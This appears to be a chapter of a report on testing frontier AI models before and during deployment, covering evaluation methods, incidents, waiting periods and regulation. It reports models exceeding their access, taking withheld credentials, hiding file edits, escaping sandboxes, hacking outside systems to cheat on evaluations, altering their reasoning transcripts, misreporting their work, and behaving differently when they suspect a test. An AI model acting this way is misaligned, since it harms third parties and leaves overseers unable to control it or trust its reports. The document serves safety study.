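A developer can protect a test by keeping it out of training, as Anthropic does with its audits. The company also never used the features in Mythos Preview's activations as a direct training signal. But it sometimes fixed training problems it had found through those features, so some indirect pressure remained.

A held-out test becomes less independent each time staff change the training because of its result. A team can therefore run some tests every few days, save others for a few important checkpoints, and use a final set only once. The final set should differ in kind from the others, because new questions in a familiar format may not reveal much if the model has learned to recognise the format.

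The checkpoint the developer chooses also needs a fresh test. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes a careful example from research on making models' reasoning easier to monitor. The researchers set aside about a tenth of their data and chose the checkpoint that scored best on it. They then measured that checkpoint on a separate benchmark, using three monitors that had not been used in training. In the example with 20 checkpoints, 500 fresh samples would add only 5 percent to the 10,000 already tested, and on average would show the true failure rate of 2 percent. If the checkpoint fails and the team picks another, the new one needs fresh samples too.

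Developers should also keep a log of what they changed after each warning. The process reviews that Apollo Research proposes would rely on such a record. If one model passes a deception test the first time and another passes only after six rounds of corrective training, the second result is weaker evidence of honesty. The log is more useful if the developer saves the checkpoints and transcripts from before each change, so that reviewers can later apply tests that didn't exist at the time.

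Some damage to written reasoning may be repairable. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and Bakker (2026) took three test models whose reasoning had become less informative and trained them to connect their reasoning more closely to their output. This restored most or all of what the monitors had lost. If the method works on frontier models, it could make them easier to monitor in use, but it would not recover a warning from an earlier checkpoint that nobody saved.

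Nobody yet knows how many rounds of correction are too many. Apollo Research would like a measure that developers could report and compare, but expects no agreement on one until companies begin sharing these records.

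## What tests on the near-final model find and miss

A model's final weights, tools and safeguards come together only in the last weeks before release. For most faults, tests run then come closer to real use than any earlier check. Testers don't have to guess what further training will do, or how the model will behave once it can open files and send messages. They can attack the safeguards that customers will face and watch people from outside the project use the product.

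The results can determine whether a company releases a model at all. Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, which Claude Opus 4.6 had managed only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview picked out the most useful flaws very reliably. When staff removed the two it used most, it still did better than the older models. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so it didn't measure the danger to an ordinary Firefox user. But because of findings like these, Anthropic offered the model only to partners who would use it for defence.

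Outside testers found a different weakness. They started the model partway through a conversation in which it appeared to have already sabotaged its own safeguards, and it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage.

Testers still have to invent the situations they put the near-final model in. They can miss a fault because they didn't think of the situation that provokes it, because they didn't try often enough, or because the model recognised the test.

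### Twenty-four hours with Mythos Preview

Anthropic's 24-hour assessment of Mythos Preview in February 2026 is a well-documented example of a check that missed something important. It was the last check before staff could use the model in agentic tools, although training continued for several weeks afterwards. Results during training had suggested that the model would be unusually capable, so Anthropic wanted some assurance that it would not damage the company's systems.

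The dozen or so assessments covered much more than the replayed prompts and attempted weight theft described earlier. The team ran a scaled-up version of the automated behavioural audit, then repeated it while suppressing the activations associated with being tested. The team also measured how well the model could evade safeguards and how much it could work out in a single pass through its network, without writing anything down. They checked whether the model was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities and reviewed its recent behaviour in training. Security specialists tried to get the model to steal root cryptographic keys, which protect many other secrets.

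The results were mostly reassuring. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The model refused to help steal the weights or the keys, even under pressure, and in one case it told the user about a malicious system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) instead of following it.

Other findings were more worrying. The model was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing. It was also better at reasoning without writing its steps down, which made it more plausible that it could plan something without leaving a trace in its written reasoning. It misrepresented its work too, for example by claiming to have completed steps it hadn't or submitting mathematical proofs it knew were wrong. The team combined its findings into a single recommendation to go ahead, which research leaders reviewed before opening the agentic tools to staff.

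The most concerning behaviour appeared only later, while staff were using the model and Anthropic was monitoring it. When a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation job, it stopped all similar jobs for every user, despite specific warnings to be careful. In several cases, the model searched the memory of running programs and obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. Once, it found a way to edit files without permission and made sure the changes would not appear in the project's history. Anthropic believes these were reckless attempts to finish the assigned task, not steps towards a hidden goal.

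One of the worst incidents came from a test, but the version tested was already in internal use. A simulated user asked the model to escape from a sandbox and send the researcher a message. The model did both, and also posted, unprompted, details of its method on several obscure but public websites.

Comparisons with older models had wrongly suggested that the risk was lower. On every assessment that isolated the model's decisions, all the versions Anthropic used looked safer than Opus 4.6. The added risk came from the model's greater ability and from staff giving it more access with less supervision. Suppose a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one, but staff use it for ten times as many unsupervised tasks and each failure does twice the damage. The expected harm is ten times as great, but a test that measures only the rate of misbehaviour would show an improvement.

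### Why a day was not enough

In a later review, Anthropic gave several reasons for missing the behaviour. The AI investigator that runs the audit cannot easily simulate very long sessions, and the worst behaviour was so rare that the team would have needed many such sessions to see it. Restricting access to a small group made the assessment safer but reduced the variety of work the model was given. The team also had only a day, so it concentrated on the most blatant failures.

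The conflict over access is the hardest of these to resolve. Hundreds of engineers with different projects will put a model in situations that a dozen testers would never think of, but the assessment is supposed to approve that access first. A company could open access gradually under strict monitoring, so that early users expose the model to more kinds of situations while it can still do little damage. The first weeks of internal use would then be part of the test, and some faults would appear in real work.

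Anthropic considers the assessment worthwhile and plans to repeat it for future models. It intends to rehearse the evaluations on an even earlier snapshot, so that staff can fix problems with the tests before the assessment, and to run more of them inside the agentic tools its staff use. Monitoring internal use is still necessary. Anthropic reported that it again caught rare misbehaviour in a later model, Mythos 5.1.

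### How many trials a rare fault needs

If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to *e*⁻ⁿᵖ when *p* is small. This chance falls to 0.05 when *np* is about 3, so the team needs about 3/*p* trials to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case.

By the same rule, a team that runs 3,000 trials and sees no misbehavior can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent. A model that misbehaves in 0.1 percent of sessions would still do so a thousand times a day if it handled a million sessions a day.

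Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran AI agents 21,730 times on public benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 a run (*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, 2025). At that price per trial, the rule gives these costs.

| Rate of the fault | Trials for a 95% chance of seeing it | Cost at $1.84 a trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | $550 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | $5,500 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | $55,000 |
| 0.0002% | 1.5 million | $2.8 million |

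Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01 percent of the model's responses, and clearly dishonest behaviour in less than 0.0002 percent. In some of the dishonest cases, an early version that had been asked to find security holes inserted some itself and claimed to have discovered them. The team of ten from the first section could not afford to look for behaviour that rare by random testing, which would cost more than its entire two million dollars. The standard audit of 2,300 sessions would have about a 21 percent chance of showing a fault that occurs in 0.01 percent of sessions, and less than a half percent chance of showing one that occurs in 0.0002 percent.

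These comparisons are rough. Anthropic's rates are upper limits, and they apply to single responses. A long session contains many responses, so the model has more chances to misbehave, but each session also costs far more than $1.84. The rule also assumes that someone notices every case. If reviewers catch only half, the team needs twice as many trials.

Testers can find a fault in far fewer sessions by choosing situations where it is likely. Anthropic found that attempts to get around restrictions were most common when the model lacked the access it needed for its task, or when an outage or bug was blocking it. Suppose a tool breaks in 1 percent of sessions, and the model tries a forbidden workaround in 1 percent of those. The overall rate is 0.01 percent, so random testing needs 30,000 sessions, but testers who break the tool in every session need only 300. They first have to know that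 broken tools matter, though, and Anthropic learned much of this from internal use.

Testers can also reduce the number of trials they need by measuring how close the model comes to misbehaving. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability that each test prompt will produce a given unwanted behaviour. This probability is negligible for most prompts but much higher for a few, and the highest value rises predictably as researchers try more prompts.

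In a simplified example, the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10 million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance. If the highest chance keeps growing a hundredfold with each tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest of 100,000 will have a 1 in 10 chance. The team can then predict that a harmful answer will appear soon after release, even though it has never seen one. The actual method uses the statistics of extreme values. Its forecasts, which covered behaviour such as helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power, held for up to a thousand times as many prompts as the researchers had tested.

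This would be very useful in the last weeks before a release, when a team can't run millions of trials. But the forecast holds only if users' prompts resemble the test prompts. It probably would not have corrected the February assessment, because Anthropic's audit did not reproduce the long sessions in which the trouble occurred, and the forecast would have applied only to the situations the audit tested.

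Searching many existing transcripts has a similar weakness. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases. It missed a fourth because the search that selected the transcripts had overlooked a set of tests with internet access, so a larger sample from the tests it did cover would not have helped. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed any, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

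All four incidents happened in evaluations built by one outside partner. The testers told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. The model was also running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. Late tests use the most capable version of a model and often remove its protections, so a setup mistake can do real damage.

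### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is probably being tested. It reduces the fidelity of late tests in particular, because the finished model is usually best able to notice that an email address looks invented or that a tool's replies are inconsistent. OpenAI reported in December 2026 that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

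The published figures for Anthropic's models are high, but they measure different things. In about 29 percent of transcripts from its main behavioural tests of Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs in the model's internal activations that the model was considering whether it was being tested. Anthropic had not applied this method to earlier models. For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, the company used a stricter definition, counting a transcript only if the activations connected the model's awareness to a concrete choice or action. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses this definition. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), covers separate tests of a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

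| Model | Tester | What the tester counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Internal signs that the model considered it might be in a test | 29% |
| Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | Internal signs that awareness of a test shaped a choice | 43% |
| Mythos 5.2, pre-release | UK AISI | Model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% |

On the stricter measure, which Anthropic applied in the same way to all four models, Mythos 5.2 scored 43 percent, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. This is a real increase, but a smaller one than the table's figures of 29 and 96 percent suggest. Those two figures can't be compared directly because the definitions and the tests both changed.

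None of these figures measures how much awareness changes the test results. In the worst case, a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in a share *a* of trials and misbehaves at rate *p* in the rest, the measured rate is (1 − *a*)*p*. A true rate of 2 percent would then appear as 1.4 percent with 29 percent awareness and 0.08 percent with 96 percent awareness. At 96 percent, the team would need 25 times as many trials to see a single case as it would if the model never suspected a test.

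*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The tests measured how an agent responds when it meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, whereas most people worry that models will do better in tests.

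The likely reason is that the models misjudged what the tests were for. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose or a wrong one moved its results substantially in opposite directions. A model might treat a test as a measure of persistence and push past a warning that it would respect in ordinary work. A late test can therefore raise a false alarm, which is disruptive just before release.

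There is also some evidence that models behave better when they suspect a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent. Fable 5.1's cheating hardly changed, from 57 to 53 percent. The experiment used one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative. The result may not contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the added sentence also hinted at what the test was measuring.

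cheema would like Anthropic to report the direction and size of the effect as well as how often awareness occurs. A developer can estimate both by running the same tests with awareness suppressed, as Anthropic did in February, or by comparing test results with behaviour in similar situations in real use, as OpenAI has begun to do. The comparison with real use seems more trustworthy, because altering a model's activations may change more than its awareness.

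Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They used simulations to replay a July 2026 UK AISI cybersecurity test in which Claude Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In the replays, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. A failed test should carry more weight than a passed one if the model may have recognised both as tests.

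### Less time, and sometimes a different model

A company in a hurry is most tempted to shorten late tests because, unlike the training-run assessments that Apollo Research proposes, they delay the release.

Criddle (2025) reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Financial Times) that OpenAI had cut the time for testing its newest models from months to days. Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. For the model o3, some testers had less than a week. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

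Both accounts can be true, because automation shortens tests that run thousands of prompts and score the answers, but helps less when an expert needs several weeks to work out what to ask. The abilities that took two months to find in GPT-4 presumably required that kind of expert work. Whether days are enough therefore depends on how much of the testing looks for new problems rather than repeating known questions.

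The article also reported that OpenAI had run some safety tests on earlier checkpoints and not on the model it released. A former member of its technical staff called this bad practice. OpenAI said the checkpoints were basically identical to the released models. That may well be right when the later changes are small, but it needs checking, because a short round of training can change behaviour a great deal, as in OpenAI's own experiment with 120 corrective examples. The precaution that takes the least work is to repeat a sample of the tests on the released version and investigate any result that has changed by more than chance would explain.

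Testing a slightly older version is common, partly because outsiders need time to work. Some outside testers of Mythos Preview used an early snapshot in simulated attacks on computer networks, and it completed an attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours. Its results were still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so the testers treated them as a lower bound on its ability. An older snapshot can also behave differently from the final model. Anthropic compared an earlier version with competitors' models, and expected that version to be less robust than the final one.

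Human trials are harder to compress than automated tests. Suppose a developer recruits 40 novices for a laboratory task, gives half of them the model and pays each person $300 a day for five days. Pay alone comes to $60,000, and laboratory space, materials and supervisors cost extra. For about the same money, the developer could run 30,000 automated trials at the benchmark price. The human trial yields one comparison between two groups of 20, and with groups that small, chance could hide a fairly large effect or suggest one that isn't there. But the human trial measures what people can achieve with the model's help, which no number of automated questions can establish.

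Much of the preparation for a late test can happen earlier, because recruiting participants, writing scenarios, connecting the real tools and finding mistakes in the graders don't require the final weights. If a team has twelve working days for late tests and would spend five of them getting the tests to work, rehearsing on an earlier checkpoint could free most of those five days for testing.

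## Risks that arise before a model is released

Tests in the last weeks before release protect customers, but by then the developer's own staff have often been using the model for some time. Anthropic gave its staff access to Mythos Preview 42 days before it published the system card. Even a perfect check just before release can't prevent harm that a model has already done during internal use or during a test.

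METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), an early statement of this argument, compares testing before release with crash tests for cars and clinical trials for medical devices. Testing before release suits products that mainly endanger their buyers, because a car can't hurt its buyer until it is sold. But a powerful AI model can endanger the public while its developer is only storing it or using it in-house.

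Thieves could steal a model's weights and use the model without its safeguards. Stopping public or internal use ends the risks of that use, but the weights remain worth stealing for as long as the company keeps them. Employees could misuse a model that few people outside the company know about, and testing the model after the misuse has started is too late to prevent it. An AI agent with unwanted goals could sabotage research, copy its own weights to computers outside the company's control, or persuade people to help it. METR thinks some of this could happen even during training.

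METR wants developers to keep the tests they run before release, which can stop customers from using a model for cybercrime or for help with weapons, and to add earlier ones. At a minimum, it wants them to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It also wants developers to secure the weights of their existing models before building a stronger one, and to forecast a model's abilities so that they don't train one their safeguards can't handle.

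The same model can be riskier inside the company than outside. Staff give it tools and source code that no customer could, and may run it without the public product's safeguards. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports a September briefing by Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI. Chan said that models inside the laboratories haven't necessarily had much safety testing, and that the evaluations companies publish may not represent the settings the models actually ran in. He thought missing safeguards were potentially a factor in some recent incidents, but did not name any of them.

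### Two failures during testing

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The attackers turned out to be OpenAI models. During an internal evaluation, they had bypassed internet restrictions, left the test environment and compromised Hugging Face's production systems. Gioino reports that they did this to cheat on the evaluation, and that they had also breached a second company. OpenAI had deliberately left its safeguards off for the test, and its monitoring failed to flag the models' actions.

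Apollo Research argues that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught this. That seems right, because the harm came from internal models during development, and a test of the finished version would have started after the break-in. The incident is a good argument for earlier checks but weaker evidence for the training-run assessments that Apollo proposes, because simpler checks might have been enough.

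OpenAI could have hired specialists to attack the test environment from the inside before putting a capable model in it. It could also have planted examples of forbidden behaviour in the agents' records to test whether its monitoring detected them. Reviewers might have found a warning in those records, since the agents had been passing notes to one another for months. None of these checks was certain to work. The specialists might have missed a route that the models found, and the notes may have looked less alarming before anyone knew what they would lead to. According to Chan's colleague Sam Manning, the agents also tried to hide what they had done and alter the transcripts of their reasoning.

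Anthropic's incidents, described in the previous section, had a simpler cause. An outside partner had connected its test machines to the internet by mistake. These incidents also happened during testing, when the models were running without the monitoring and classifiers that Anthropic uses on its public versions.

A short script on each machine could have provided a much simpler first check by trying to open an outside web page and cancelling the test if the page loaded. This would have taken seconds and required no knowledge of the model. The script would probably not have stopped the OpenAI models, because their environment restricted internet access and they found a way around the restrictions.

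In both cases, testers had a legitimate reason to remove protections, because refusals can hide what a model can do. But removing them leaves the test environment as the main barrier between the model and other people's computers. The environment therefore has to be secure even if the model refuses nothing, and someone has to check it before the first run. This is hard to get right, and in September OpenAI disclosed another escape from a test environment and paused training for the second time in three months.

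Some failures seem to appear only once people use a model for real work. OpenAI paused internal use of its model for long tasks because of failures its existing evaluations had missed, and concluded that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour. An early check can make a model's first internal use less dangerous, but it can't replace limited use under close monitoring.

### What the new measures block

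After these incidents, companies and outside researchers put forward measures that stop development at different points. OpenAI published guidelines for training in September 2026 and an account of its safeguards at each stage in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced several steps by the company and outlined a federal law. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, which the researcher annawang (2026) wrote in a personal capacity, proposed a fixed wait before any internal use.

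| Measure | What it blocks | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training guidelines | A frontier reinforcement-learning run | Until senior leaders accept the safety documentation |
| OpenAI's network alarm | A training job whose model has reached the internet | No set period |
| Anthropic's delay | Pretraining of its next generation of models | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Use of a new frontier model to improve future models | 14 days after training |
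| Amodei's proposed law | The same use, at every frontier company | 60 to 90 days at first |
| annawang's proposal | All internal use except safety testing | 10 days at first, perhaps rising to 90 |

OpenAI's guidelines first apply after pretraining. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

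卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news account, describes OpenAI's procedure for reviewing training runs. The documentation must cover the training, the test environment that contains the model, and the monitoring. A member of another team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent report that the training team must answer. The reviewers include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. OpenAI was still introducing these rules when it published them.

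The dissent report is a sensible addition because the people who want to continue a run would otherwise write the whole case for continuing it. But all the reviewers work for the company. The guidelines also give auditors and internal oversight bodies access to the documentation so they can check its claims.

The November account describes protections that work while a model is running. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI now trains models in environments without an internet connection and automatically stops the job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. It can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but that doesn't include the time needed to detect a problem. In the Hugging Face incident, the monitoring failed to flag the agents' behaviour, so a faster stop would have made little difference until someone noticed.

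Anthropic's two measures deal with different risks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company moved the start of pretraining from November to January to improve alignment and better protect the next model's weights, and that it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident prompted the delay. Delaying pretraining is the only measure in the table that addresses METR's point about theft, because there are no weights to steal until pretraining starts.

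The 14-day waiting period starts after training and covers one kind of use. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic won't apply the new model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" during this period. Under that wording, the company can use the model for other internal work from the first day, so incidents like those with early versions of Mythos Preview, such as stopping other people's jobs, could still happen during the wait.

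If staff first use the model internally for work where mistakes matter less, the developer can also learn how it behaves before using it to help build its successor. A sabotaged successor would be much harder to fix than a cancelled job. The developer still needs a separate check, like Anthropic's 24-hour assessment, before the less sensitive work begins.

The rule annawang suggests would close this gap by allowing only safety testing during the wait. Before the wait starts, the developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights. Any change to the weights produces a different fingerprint, so the auditor could later confirm, without holding the model, which version the developer tested. The rule would cover a family of models once one of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait. In an emergency, the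 auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident.

### Whether waiting makes a model safer

A fixed waiting period does not make a model safe by itself. A company could file the hash, leave the model on a server for ten days without testing it, and then give it to every employee. Even a company that tests thoroughly could approve a dangerous model, as Anthropic's experience in February shows. The waiting period only guarantees that nobody has to choose between finishing the tests and letting colleagues start work.

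That guarantee is still useful, because more money can't speed up some tests. A team with a large budget can run a thousand copies of a model at once and look for a rare failure in each. But if a fault appears only after an agent has built up three weeks of memories, no number of copies will reveal it in ten days. This is one reason annawang gives for lengthening the wait as models improve. Long tasks, memory and large groups of cooperating agents produce problems that are hard to find quickly.

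A badly designed waiting period could also reduce testing. Suppose the final stage of training takes 60 days and the developer saves a checkpoint for testing every 10 days. If training had to stop for 10 days after each of the six checkpoints, the model would be ready for internal use after 120 days. A developer who saved only the last checkpoint would be ready after 70 days, so developers would have a reason to test less often. annawang would therefore let training continue during the wait, which makes the total 70 days in both cases. Stopping training would also let unused improvements in methods accumulate, and progress could then jump when training resumed.

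The hash creates a similar problem for repairs. If testers find a fault on the eighth day and the team fixes it with a little more training, the weights change and the ten days start again. The team might prefer to leave a minor fault alone. Letting the clock start from any "sufficiently similar" checkpoint, an option annawang mentions, would avoid this, but someone would have to judge whether two checkpoints are similar enough. OpenAI changed a model's behaviour dramatically by training it on about 120 examples, so two versions may behave differently even if little training separates them.

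Other critics think these waits are too short to slow AI progress much. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the group's model, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

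The group expects waiting periods to have a larger effect if companies keep them up as AI takes over more of the research. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to estimate how much such a period would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
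| AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60–90 days) |
| AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60–90 days) |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

The periods in brackets show how long the longer wait is. The later milestones move by more than one wait, presumably because the waits for successive models add up. They don't move by years, because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. All the figures depend on one model of how AI research will speed up, so the agreement between the two sets of estimates is not independent confirmation. Lifland also stresses that the estimates are very uncertain.

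These forecasts are about pace, and a short postponement can still be useful for testing. Spending six weeks on securing the weights may improve security even if it delays dangerous capabilities by only three days. But it would be wrong to say this gives society six extra weeks to prepare. Häggström considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate for that purpose and thinks companies need to stop rather than slow down slightly.

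Competition limits how long any one company will wait. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. A law that applied to every American company would remove much of the domestic disadvantage of waiting, but foreign developers could continue. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and therefore requires an international agreement. Amodei considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable. He also argues, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

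The objection about rivals applies mostly to the long waits. A company won't lose its lead by checking that its test machines are offline, and it can spend a few weeks attacking its own monitoring before the next model arrives without delaying anything. The failures at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that developers haven't yet done all of these quicker checks.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

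Outside evaluators have usually tested models by sending prompts and reading the answers through an external connection. They can't learn this way whether a company's monitoring works or what its internal agents can access. An embedded evaluator has roughly an employee's access to internal systems, staff and documents. Nuclear power stations, banks and meat plants already have inspectors on site.

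Charnock and colleagues describe the first two attempts at a frontier AI company. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring internal agents and found several unknown weaknesses. That is a good result for so little work, although the staff who helped also spent time on it. The pilot covered agent monitoring, so the employee had little reason to examine the network settings of a partner's test machines.

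METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August investigating the Hugging Face incident. They couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There were so many records that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. An evaluator who already knew the company's systems could have started sooner and might already have had the right access.

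Partly for that reason, Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously, not only after something goes wrong. The assessments would start with how the company monitors and restricts its internal agents, and how well its models are aligned. Evaluators would see what employees doing similar work can see, and the company would have to give reasons for refusing a request. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators would note any removal that affected their conclusions.

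The main drawbacks of hosting evaluators are the staff time it takes and the risk to trade secrets. A company may also worry that evaluators will report improper conduct, which could lead to lawsuits. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have nevertheless committed to hosting such evaluators, and Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with them.

Under this proposal, evaluators can't stop a training run or keep a model from staff. They can take a serious concern to a senior employee, then to the board or a similar body, and eventually perhaps to a government. They are most useful alongside a rule that blocks something, because they can check whether the company is following it. For instance, an evaluator inside Anthropic could confirm that nobody had used a new model for capabilities research on the ninth day.

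### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, regulates internal use mainly by making companies describe what they do. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how it reviews risks and safeguards when deciding whether to use a frontier model extensively in-house. It must also explain how the developer manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must send a summary of its assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. The law does not require a model to pass any test before internal use, nor does it set a minimum waiting period.

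The company therefore has considerable freedom to decide what to check and when. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act. The framework's risk assessments cover models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", models used internally. The internal assessments concern models that circumvent oversight, which fits the Hugging Face incident but not METR's example of an employee who misuses a model.

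SB 53 is more specific about public release. Before releasing a frontier model, a large developer must publish a report on its catastrophic risk assessments, its evaluations and the part outsiders played in them. New York's RAISE Act imposes the same requirements from the start of 2027. Charnock and colleagues note that SB 315 in Illinois requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. The European Union's code of practice also calls for independent evaluation.

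Rules tied to release could increase the risks from internal use. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post in the AI Futures Project's notes, argues that they can widen the gap between the models a company uses and the models the public knows about. Four months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, the public still had no access. If a company uses an unreleased model to build a stronger one, a hidden fault could spread to the successor while outsiders have little chance to notice. The post tentatively recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. It also suggests that companies release models close to automating AI research before using them for that research.

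The post concedes that delaying release probably reduces short-term misuse of models that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Its argument is stronger for a model whose main danger is misalignment than for one that would give millions of people a dangerous skill. Limiting internal use until testing is finished would address the danger of misalignment without increasing the risk of misuse.

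Amodei's outline for a federal law would require companies to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would let the government block either step. Lifland supports that power but expects disputes over how to use it, because nobody can yet measure these risks well enough to settle such disputes. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum, so that states could go further in most areas.

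Amodei calls the proposal an early outline of possible legislation. In the passages Lifland quotes, it would also require testing by government agencies or outside organisations they license, and make every frontier company admit embedded evaluators. A qualified agency could extend the waiting period well beyond the initial 60 to 90 days.

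## Calculating how to divide the effort

A safety team can compare testing plans by their expected cost, which is the average cost of each plan over many similar models. To calculate it, the team needs the price of each check, its detection rate, the cost of repairs, the cost of a fault that escapes testing, and the probability that the model has the fault. The cost of an escaped fault usually matters most. If it is very large, the best plan hardly depends on whether late repairs cost more than early ones.

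### Two checks and one fault

Suppose the team checks for one kind of fault twice, once early, during training, and once late, on the near-final model. The figures in this table are invented, but the two checks together cost about as much as the ten-person team's budget from the first section.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Probability that the model has the fault | 20% |
| *x* | Cost of the early check | $0.1 million |
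| *y* | Cost of the late check | $2 million |
| *d*₁ | Detection rate of the early check | 40% |
| *d*₂ | Detection rate of the late check, among faults the early check missed | 80% |
| *R*₁ | Cost of repairing a fault found early | $0.5 million |
| *R*₂ | Cost of repairing a fault found late | $10 million |
| *L* | Cost of an escape | $500 million or $20 million |

If the model has the fault, there are three possible outcomes. The early check finds it with probability *d*₁, and the team pays *R*₁. The early check misses it and the late check finds it with probability (1 − *d*₁)*d*₂, and the team pays *R*₂. Both checks miss it with probability (1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂), and the escape costs *L*. The team pays for the checks whether or not the model has the fault, so:

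Expected cost = *x* + *y* + *p*[*d*₁*R*₁ + (1 − *d*₁)*d*₂*R*₂ + (1 − *d*₁)(1 − *d*₂)*L*]

*A Model and Sensitivity Analysis of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (Wagner, 2006) gives a more detailed formula of this kind for ordinary software. It also multiplies the probabilities that successive checks miss a fault, and it accounts for mistakes in one document that cause further mistakes in later ones.

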